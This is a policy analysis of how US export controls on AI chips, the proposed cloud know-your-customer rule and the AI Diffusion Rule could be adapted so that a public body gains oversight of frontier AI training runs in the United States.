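# Using export-control tools for AI chips to oversee frontier AI development in the United States

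## Export controls on AI chips and what domestic oversight would need

Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without government permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors powerful enough to train or run advanced AI systems, mainly to keep China from using American hardware for its military and for surveillance. To enforce the controls, officials and researchers have built or proposed ways of finding out who buys the chips, who rents time on them, where they are and what runs on them. These tools are meant for foreign buyers, but in principle the government could also use them to oversee frontier developers, the American companies that train the most capable models, when those companies use chips in the United States.

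The question is timely in late 2026 because frontier models are rapidly becoming more capable, and because people inside the AI companies, as well as their critics, are now calling for development to be paced. Anyone who wants to slow or check a large training run first has to know that it is under way. Meanwhile, Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

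### Chips, licences and BIS

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference point for AI chips. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report by the think tank IFP, it belongs to Nvidia's previous generation of chips but still powers some of the largest American AI data centres. Analysts measure the computing capacity of data centres with newer chips in "H100-equivalents".

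The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An export licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid.

An exporter makes four checks to find out whether it needs a licence. It first classifies the item, and the most powerful AI chips fall under entry 3A090 on the control list. It then looks up the destination, since the same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. The location of the buyer's headquarters also matters, so a Chinese company cannot escape the rules by taking delivery through a subsidiary elsewhere. Finally, the exporter checks the end use, because some uses require a licence whatever the destination.

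If an exporter has to apply for a license, officials decide under a published policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of approval for most of the destinations it covered, and a presumption of denial for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In January 2026, the bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips below certain performance limits, such as Nvidia's H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

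Export licensing applies when a chip leaves the country, or changes hands or purpose abroad. A company in Shanghai can get around this by renting a chip in Malaysia and using it remotely, since the chip never moves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gave that gap as the reason for a new rule. (Official texts now use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced.

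These controls do not cover a sale from a chip designer in California to a data centre in Texas, because it is not an export. The November rule adds a licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia, but exempts chips going to American-headquartered companies there if someone reports the shipment. The rule therefore gives BIS a record of an American developer's cluster in Malaysia but not of the same cluster in Texas.

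### Why chips became the point of control

The idea of governing AI through its hardware goes back at least to 2018. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) is its standard statement. The paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities and institutes. They did not all favour the same policies, but they shared a two-step argument.

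A model's capabilities depend heavily on computing power, or "compute". The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only about every two years, so the growth came mostly from developers buying more chips. They did so because more compute produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's performance on its training task improves as compute, data and model size increase. A very large training run is therefore a fair but rough sign that a very capable model is coming.

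The second step is that a government can get hold of compute in a way that it cannot get hold of data, algorithms or trained models, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues rest this on four properties:

- Compute is detectable. A frontier cluster has tens of thousands of chips and draws megawatts of power.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip busy with one job is not available for another.
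- It is quantifiable, since anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed.
- A handful of firms dominate the supply chain.

Evidence since then has mostly supported the claim about detection. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents, without help from Huawei, to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 2024 paper's claim about concentration relied on figures from 2020 to 2023, when Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs and a single Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a later brief that repeats much of the argument, reports that one manufacturer,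 TSMC of Taiwan, still makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

According to the 2024 paper, waiting to regulate models until they are in use may be too late. Running a single copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, so copies are hard to find, and theft or a leak can put the trained model beyond anyone's control. A training run is easier to find because it is large, slow and located at one site or at most a few.

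The paper lists many of the real objections. Better algorithms let a later developer reach the same capability with less compute. Some dangerous models, for example in biology, may never need much compute. Reports about clusters and training runs contain commercial secrets and would attract spies. A government or a few large companies could abuse the power to ration compute. For the oversight of frontier developers, the objection about small models has the least force, since the overseer is looking for the largest runs. The objection about algorithms is stronger, because any fixed compute threshold will in time let through models as capable as those it once caught.

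Sastry and colleagues distinguish three things that control over compute can give a government: visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (deciding who gets the hardware) and enforcement. Export controls mainly provide allocation. BIS can refuse a shipment to a Chinese laboratory without learning what the laboratory meant to train. A domestic overseer presumably does not want to take chips away from American companies, so it needs visibility most. The concentration of the supply chain helps much less with that, because TSMC and Nvidia know where their chips went first but not what a customer is doing with them two years later.

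### Counting compute

Two units recur in the rules, and they measure different things. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak it achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

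Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Each has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and suppose that they run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about three times the 10^26 at which a 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model.

An outsider can estimate the first two terms from purchases, power supply or photographs, but the other two are in the operator's logs. The same 90 days give 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the utilisation assumed. An outsider also can't tell from the total what the operations were for, since the cluster could do all 3.1 × 10^26 of them answering customers' questions with an old model.

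The export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which rates a chip and not a job. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of "multiply-accumulate" steps per second, in trillions. Each such step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. By convention it counts as two operations, hence the 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. In practice one takes the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies by the bit length. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

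A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to put a chip in the top control category. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times that threshold. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives 15,832 for the H200, which has the same processing performance; the difference is due to rounding. The example cluster's total is 100,000 × 15,824, or about 1.58 billion TPP.

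Published speeds can mislead. NVIDIA advertises one exaFLOP, or 10^18 operations per second, from 256 H100s, nearly four times the speed used above. That figure is for 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and it assumes "sparse" data, which doubles the speed again because the chip skips many of the zeros. BIS counts only the speed on dense data. Bit length also affects FLOP totals. A developer who trained in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would do twice as many operations on the same cluster in the same 90 days, but the cluster's TPP would not change.

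Regulators already use TPP to administer export controls. Under the EAR, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, applicants for AI chip licences had to add up the TPP of every chip in the shipment and put the total on the form. The November rule applies the unit to whole data centres. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, "significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, or about 758 H100s. The example cluster is about 130 times larger than that threshold.

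It is still not large by 2026 standards. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's count of just over 60 very large sites, operating or under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that this one site will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. In theory, a site that size could do the example's 90 days of work in less than two days.

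Both units measure arithmetic but not memory, which also matters. That is why the January 2026 policy for China limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. An overseer who tracked only operation counts would have missed much of that growth.

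### Five questions for an overseer

If Congress or the president gave a public body the job of knowing what frontier developers are training, that body would have to answer five questions: who controls the computing power, where it is, how much there is, what it is used for, and who can act on the answers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has a similar list of what outsiders might verify about frontier AI, including capacity, location and use. A domestic overseer should also ask who controls the computing power and who can act, because the difficulties in domestic oversight are as much legal as technical.

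It is harder to tell who controls chips than who owns them. At the New Mexico site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so a register of owners would list Oracle instead of the AI developer. Most AI development happens on rented chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, and in those cases the cloud provider can give an overseer some information. Google and Meta own their computing power, so when they train a model in their own data centers, an overseer has no outside provider to ask.

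Location is the main concern in export control because a chip in the wrong country is itself a violation. Within the United States, location matters because inspectors need to know where to go. Large sites are hard to hide, though an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial plant. A training run may also be spread across several sites. The November rule accounts for this by adding together "linked data centers", sites that share work over a network as if they were one.

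Of the five questions, how much compute there is is the easiest to answer for a single site, but it is harder to answer for the whole country. The 60-odd giant sites in Liang's report hold only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. An overseer who watched only those sites would miss most of the hardware, though perhaps not most of the frontier training.

It is harder for a regulator to establish how chips are used than where they are or who owns them. Sastry and colleagues warn that the location and ownership of chips give only limited information about what they are doing, and that most AI compute goes to running finished models. Export controls could long avoid this problem because BIS could refuse a buyer based on its identity. They can no longer avoid it entirely, because the November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for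 online customers. That exemption works only if someone can tell a recommender from a language model in another company's data centre.

Domestic oversight would also need the legal authority to act. A cloud provider may have no duty to report that a customer has started an enormous training run, and an agency that receives such a report may have no authority to respond. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sketches one arrangement that would link reporting to enforcement, in which developers notify their government before training a highly capable model and providers check for that notice before releasing the computing power. BIS can simply refuse a licence for an export, but a training run in Texas doesn't need an export licence, so the overseer's authority would have to come from somewhere else.

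## Identity checks on cloud customers

A cloud provider knows who signed the contract, who pays the bill and how many hours of chip time the customer has used. Since 2021 the US government has tried to make providers check and record the identity of their foreign customers, mainly to catch hackers. BIS published the one detailed proposal to come out of this effort in January 2024. The proposal shows what an overseer could learn from customer identification, and how much Congress or an agency would have to rewrite before it covered American developers.

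The proposal follows from two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021. Foreign hackers were renting American servers briefly and moving to new ones before investigators could get the records, so the order told the Commerce Department to make providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Its legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and a national emergency over cyber attacks declared in 2015. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyber attacks, and make their foreign resellers carry out the same identity checks.

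### Who checks whom

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covers any American person or company that offers "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. This includes free trials, part of a shared machine and a server reserved for one customer. An ordinary chatbot subscription is not IaaS, because the subscriber can't install anything. American resellers count as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of American providers do not, because commenters had objected that the 2021 order did not cover them.

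Each provider would have to write and run a Customer Identification Program. For every foreign customer, and for every foreign individual who controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it, the provider would collect at least:

- a name and address, including the place from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet
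- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with dates and times.

The provider would then verify the customer's identity, from documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. BIS left the method to each provider. It dropped the idea of requiring national identity numbers because public feedback persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. Each provider would need a written procedure for refusing, restricting or closing an account when it could not verify the customer. It would keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

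American customers are exempt, but a provider has to ask every customer some questions to find out which ones are American. A "US person" includes any company organised under American law and anyone physically in the United States, whatever their nationality. If a French co-founder owns 30% of a Californian start-up, the account is exempt if she lives in San Francisco, but the provider has to identify and verify her if she lives in Paris. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on whether providers should have to delete the data once they had established that only Americans owned and used an account, whereas a domestic overseer would want them to keep it.

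Most of this information would stay with the provider. Each year the provider would certify to the Commerce Department that its program was up to date, and report how many customers it had and how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify, but it would not send a list of names. Investigators who wanted a particular customer's file would request it through the usual legal process. The department could inspect the written program on ten days' notice, assess a provider's compliance and request an audit.

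A provider could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it ran a good program for detecting abuse, but it would still have to report training runs.

### Resellers abroad

Much cloud capacity is sold through resellers, and BIS has little direct control over a reseller in, say, Singapore. The proposal therefore relies on American providers' contracts with resellers. A provider could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification program that met the same minimum standard. The provider would certify these programs every year and give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If it learned that a reseller was not complying and had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

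The Bureau of Industry and Security could not say how many such resellers there were, because only the providers know. This part of the rule matters less for domestic oversight, since American resellers would be directly subject to the rule. But it shows how an agency can make a large company police smaller ones that the agency would struggle to find.

### Reports of training runs

The reporting duty is closest to what a domestic overseer needs. A provider would have to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyber attacks. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so later adjustments to a finished model would count as well as the original run. The proposal set no size threshold and left that to later interpretive rules. Executive Order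 14110 had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations.

The provider had to file the report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A signed agreement to train a qualifying model was enough to require a report, so the department might learn of a training run before it began. A foreign reseller had the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which had to forward the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction.

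Besides the customer's identity, the report would include the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected the trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft, and any security failure in the previous four years that had let someone access weights or source code without permission. BIS could then ask for more information, and the provider would have another 15 days to answer.

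The Bureau of Industry and Security judges whether a provider knows that a model must be reported by using the export rules' definition of "knowledge", which includes being aware of a high probability and deliberately avoiding the facts. In one of the bureau's examples, a model is too small to report when training starts, but changes to the training procedure later give the provider reason to think it will qualify. The duty to report begins at that point. The provider in this example is an American company training the model for a foreign client. A provider that only rents out the machines would be far less likely to notice such changes.

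### Cutting a customer off

The reporting duty gives BIS no power to stop a training run. The proposal provides two "special measures" for that, both taken from the 2021 order. The Secretary of Commerce could forbid providers to open or keep accounts, or set conditions on those accounts, for people in a particular foreign country or for a particular foreign person. The Secretary would first have to find reasonable grounds for concluding that a significant number of people in the country use American cloud services for malicious cyber activity or resell the services to those who do, or that the person has a pattern of such conduct. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and weigh the harm to American providers and to legitimate business.

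A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary renewed it. The draft is inconsistent about when it would start. The introduction gives 30 days after publication, while the rule text gives providers at least 180 days after the decision to act. Under the later date, a developer that had just begun a 90-day training run when the decision was made could finish it three months before providers had to act. The grounds for imposing a measure also don't suit AI oversight, because training a dangerous model is not in itself malicious cyber activity. To halt a run, an overseer would need a power that took effect sooner and rested on different grounds.

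Providers that ignored the rule would face civil penalties of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### Cost, privacy and what became of the rule

BIS had already collected 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021. Most commenters expected the checks to be a burden, and several worried that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds. Commenters reported that providers had no common practice for identifying customers beyond asking for an email address and a way to pay. Some thought the checks would be futile because a competent hacker could get past them. Some wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian data-protection law, but many others wanted law enforcement to get more data, particularly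 about who registers internet domains. After the proposal came out, *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the think tank ITIF, supported its aim but also argued that several deficiencies would make it ineffective.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that identity checks would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be of much use. It got the low figure by counting 25 providers and the high one by adding all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably sell no cloud services. It allowed 20 minutes of a manager's time for each new account. In the low case, it assumed that each provider would have 100 new accounts to check per year, which seems very few for companies that sell computing worldwide.

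The cost depends mostly on the number of firms and accounts, so it would be lower in a scheme limited to frontier developers. Checking a few dozen customers at 20 minutes each would take only a day or two of work. With so few customers, the privacy concern would also be more about large companies' commercial secrets than individuals' personal details.

The cloud rule is probably dormant. By late 2026 BIS appears neither to have finished it nor to have formally withdrawn it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* names the three BIS rules that the department considered most important for the 2026 fiscal year. They deal with AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones, and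 the cloud rule is not among them.

The half of the proposal that dealt with AI has also lost its presidential backing. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the source of the reports on training runs and the checks by foreign resellers. The basic identity checks and the special measures rest on Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect.

BIS has since taken a different approach to rented chips through the licence rule of November 2026. As a result, Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators to reassess their customer checks.

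### Turning the checks on American customers

Three months before BIS published its proposal, Egan and Heim (2023) described a domestic version in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to make sure that providers identify customers who are building frontier models. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to leave ordinary developers alone and would adjust it as the technology changed. Above that threshold, providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim also wanted officials with enough expertise to design the scheme with industry and enforce it, and an effort to get other countries to adopt similar rules. They argued that the scheme would complement other measures and allow more precise control.

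Controls on cloud access can be more precise than controls on chip sales. A government that blocks a chip sale loses any say over how the buyer would have used the chip, while a cloud provider can suspend a single account and restore it the next day.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) carries the idea further by giving providers four jobs: securing the computing infrastructure and the models on it, keeping records that give the government a view of AI development, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing the rules. Of these, the BIS proposal mostly requires record-keeping. Providers would also do some enforcement by turning away customers they could not verify, dropping resellers that did not comply, and carrying out any special measure the Secretary ordered. For verification, the proposal requires providers to describe how they detect large training runs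 but does not specify a method.

To turn the 2024 text into a domestic rule, a drafter would have to remove the exemption for American customers, at least above some amount of computing power. The reporting trigger would have to be the size of the training run or the capability of the model, with no reference to cyber attacks. The special measures would need replacing because they depend on findings about foreign hackers, which would not apply to an American company. Congress would probably also have to pass a new statute, since IEEPA covers only transactions in which a foreign party has an interest. The 15-day reports, follow-up questions and annual certifications could stay much as they are.

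The identity check itself would be the least useful part. BIS designed it to catch hackers who rent cheap servers under false names, but regulators don't need it to learn that OpenAI is a customer of Microsoft. It would still help when a new company unknown to officials rents a very large cluster, or when a known developer rents through an affiliate with a different name. The question about who owns 25% or more of the customer is meant for the affiliate case, but it asks for individuals, and an overseer of frontier developers would want the name of the parent company.

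### What a provider can see

A cloud provider has each customer's contract and payment records, and knows the number and type of chips the customer has reserved. It charges by the chip-hour, meaning one chip rented for one hour, so it can count each customer's chip-hours. It also knows the network layout because it built the network. Ten thousand chips joined by very fast links in one building suggest training, while the same number spread over a dozen regions look more like a service answering users' questions. Power draw and the volume of data going in and out give further hints.

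Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of IaaS, the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, while the provider manages the underlying hardware. With an "unmanaged" service, the provider is responsible only for keeping the product available. It doesn't normally see the training data, the code or the resulting model, and it doesn't learn whether the model can design a pathogen.

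A provider would therefore have to get several items in the proposed training report from its customer, including the estimated number of operations and how the weights are protected. A provider can say with authority that a company has rented 50,000 chips for three months. To report that the company is training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would have to guess or rely on what it has been told. But the proposal requires the provider to certify that the report is true, which gives it a reason to press the customer for an answer.

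### One run, four providers

The earlier example of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days shows how far chip-hours will take an overseer. The bill would show

100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 216 million chip-hours

At a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, that is at most 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The true figure depends on utilisation, which the bill doesn't show. Suppose the developer splits the work evenly between four providers, a plausible number since the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that four large companies dominate the market.

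| Utilisation | Whole run (FLOP) | Each provider's share (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.39 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.78 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^26 | 1.17 × 10^26 |

If the reporting threshold is 10^26 operations, the whole run exceeds it in every row. At 40% utilisation, the run is about three times the threshold, but each of the four providers supplies only about 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so all four could follow the rule and report nothing. Each provider's share exceeds the threshold only if utilisation is above about 51%.

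One remedy is for providers to report amounts well below the trigger and for a public body to add them up for each customer. This would work only if all four providers identified the customer in the same way, which is one reason to collect customers' names and owners.

Another option is to set the trigger in chip-hours, which the provider can count. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 27.8 million chip-hours on H100s running at full speed. If that were the trigger, each of the four providers, with 54 million chip-hours recorded, would have to report, and the developer would need eight providers to stay below it. For other chips, the regulator could scale the hours by TPP. The drawback is that many innocent customers would also reach the trigger. Anyone who rented about 12,900 H100s for 90 days would reach 27.8 million hours, as would anyone who rented 3,200 for a year, even if they were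 only running a finished model. The overseer would get many more reports and would have to ask what each cluster was for.

Splitting a single training run evenly between providers is awkward because chips in different companies' data centres exchange data slowly. Developers are more likely to divide the work by stage, with the main training run at one provider and later rounds of training at another. The BIS definition counts each stage as training, but the proposal does not say whether a provider should include a competitor's work in its total. It mentions the compute used in "pre-training", the main run, as one possible test. If that became the only test, the provider hosting the later stages would have nothing to measure, although those stages may add a good deal to what the model can do.

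### The precedent of the banks

The cloud proposal clearly borrows from bank regulation. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced it, the agency pointed to customer checks in other industries. American banks have had to run a "Customer Identification Program" under the USA PATRIOT Act since 2003, and must form a reasonable belief that they know who each customer is. The proposal's 25% ownership test and special measures also come from bank regulation. The special measures resemble the Treasury's power to cut foreign banks and countries off from the American financial system over money laundering.

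The most important feature of the bank rules for domestic use is that they apply to Americans as well as foreigners. A bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, adding together those a customer makes on the same day. Splitting a sum to stay below the limit is a crime. All the reports go to one office, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which can match what a customer did at different banks. A cloud scheme would need both a central office and a ban on splitting. The BIS proposal would send every report of a training run to the Commerce Department. It does not ban splitting a run, although its general ban on conspiring to break the rules might catch a crude attempt.

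Reporting is harder for a cloud provider than for a bank. A bank can see the amount of money it has to report, but a cloud provider sees only how many hours of computing a customer uses and has to infer whether that use is reportable. Courts have also been lenient about government access to bank records, and may not treat computing records the same way.

Banks have sometimes failed to monitor their customers properly. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and paid about $3 billion in penalties after money launderers moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. It had limited spending on the controls that should have caught them. A cloud provider would be more tempted to neglect its checks, because a frontier developer may be its largest customer and the provider may own part of the developer. An overseer would be unwise to rely on the provider's report without a way to check it.

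### Developers that own their chips

Customer checks can work only on developers that rent computing power. Among the leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, on top of its arrangements with Oracle. Anthropic, which already trained on Amazon's chips, arranged to use up to a million of Google's and to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. Each therefore has at least three large providers, so pooling is a practical problem.

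Some of these providers are also investors, a case that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers in another of its examples. In it, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for computing time. If the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a qualifying model, BIS treats the investment itself as a transaction to report. A domestic rule would need the same clause. Under such a rule, Google would have to report on Anthropic, which it partly owns and which competes with Google's Gemini models. Anthropic might reasonably object to telling Google when its next training run will start.

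Identity checks on cloud customers would not cover the models that Google, Meta and xAI train on their own machines. Google trains Gemini on chips of its own design in its own data centres. Meta has built its own clusters, though it also rents capacity, and xAI built the Colossus sites in Tennessee to train its own models. Under the 2024 definitions, a company that trains a model on its own machines isn't providing a service to anyone, so it has nothing to report. A scheme that covered only rented computing power would place Anthropic under close oversight but miss Google entirely, which would be unfair to Anthropic and leave the overseer with incomplete information. It would also give developers a reason to buy chips instead of renting them. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on data centres built for its own use.

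Legal ownership of the chips is also an imperfect test, because a developer can lease chips from a finance company for several years and run them itself, or put its own chips in someone else's building. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example of the second arrangement, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a third party's building. The Bureau made the company doing the training responsible for the report, not the building's owner. That is sensible, since a landlord who supplies floor space and electricity knows even less than a cloud provider. But if the company were training the model for itself, neither it nor the landlord would have to tell the government anything.

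Congress could close the gap by treating a developer's computing division as a provider and its research division as the customer. The company would then check its own identity and report on itself, so the cloud rule would in effect become a reporting requirement for developers.

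## Licences for chips and data centres: the AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement

Identity checks on cloud customers miss developers that own their machines. A licence to acquire chips could cover them, because it would apply to whoever buys the hardware. In January 2025 BIS issued its most elaborate licensing scheme for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the computing power that companies could install in most of the world. Its conditions for large operators would also have given BIS a count of the chips those operators had in the United States. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 replaced it with a narrower one on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Neither rule licenses American data centres, but the Diffusion Rule contains many of the parts a domestic licence would need.

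### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement for some destinations. The bureau wanted the rule to apply worldwide because Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also wanted to know where the chips were, who was using them and for what.

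The list covered the United States and eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. A company based in a listed country could receive chips there without a licence if it signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies based elsewhere or rent those companies enough computing power to train a very large model. Once a buyer's orders reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send the certificate to BIS.

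For China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, the existing presumption of denial stayed in place.

All other countries, such as Poland and Brazil, were in between. A buyer there could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under an exception for small orders. The seller had to ship without a distributor and notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The seller needed a licence for larger orders. BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its allocation for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million TPP, about 49,900 H100s, and would then refuse further applications. A government could have its allocation doubled if it gave the US government assurances about protecting the chips. BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally limited licences to one year to keep its count accurate.

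### Validated end users

A company that wanted more than this could apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to become a validated end user. BIS approves these companies in advance, so exporters can ship to them without a separate licence each time. BIS originally used this status for companies in China and India. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended the status to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule then split the data-centre version into "universal" and "national" status.

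Universal status was for companies based in a listed country. One approval let such a company build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, as long as it told BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new site. National status was also open to companies from the middle group, but it covered one country at a time. An applicant had to list its current and potential customers and explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the country.

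Each national validated end user had its own limit in each country, which began at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose in steps to 5.064 billion in 2027. These limits equal almost exactly 40,000 and 320,000 H100s, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) evidently calculated them in H100s. They were meant to keep each company's cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed for the most advanced models. Chips for validated companies would not count against the host country's allocation, according to BIS's published answers to questions about the rule.

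In return, the companies had to accept security conditions. Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the federal government's standard security levels for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Each company had to log how people used its systems and vet everyone with unescorted access. It also had to keep the weights of the largest closed models on machines that held no other organisation's data, and limit how fast data could leave those machines through any connection, which makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights.

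Another condition barred a validated company from training a model of the largest class outside the listed countries, or renting out computing power for such training to a company based outside them. The validated company could still let those customers use finished models. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would forbid this only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing inside the United States.

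### A count of chips at home

A company with universal status could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7% in any one unlisted country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore install up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could be in unlisted countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as India.

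BIS could not have checked these shares without knowing each company's total. If it knew only that a company had 400,000 H100s abroad, it could not tell whether the company had another 400,000 in the United States, which would be allowed, or only 100,000, which would not.

The rule required every validated company to send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" on 1 February and 1 August each year, covering its parent companies and subsidiaries. The part on installed chips excluded both the embargoed countries and every country not on the list of allies, leaving only the allies and the United States. This may have been a drafting mistake, since an export agency would be more interested in the excluded countries. Companies also had to break down their total computing power everywhere except in the embargoed countries. On a plain reading, both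 parts included American sites, because the United States was on the rule's own list of destinations.

The rule would have made some American companies report their domestic chips, site by site, twice a year. Only companies that wanted validated status would have had to report, and a developer with no plans to build abroad had no reason to apply. The owner of the chips had to apply, and an operator needed its own approval if it was a different company. At the New Mexico site, for example, Oracle would have reported the chips that OpenAI uses. Universal status did not require a list of customers. BIS would have learned how many chips a company had at a site in Texas, but not which developer was renting them or what it was training.

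The coverage would have been almost the reverse of the 2024 cloud proposal's. Google and Meta also run data centres in other countries, so they would have had good reason to apply. As renters, OpenAI and Anthropic would have appeared only indirectly, through their suppliers' holdings.

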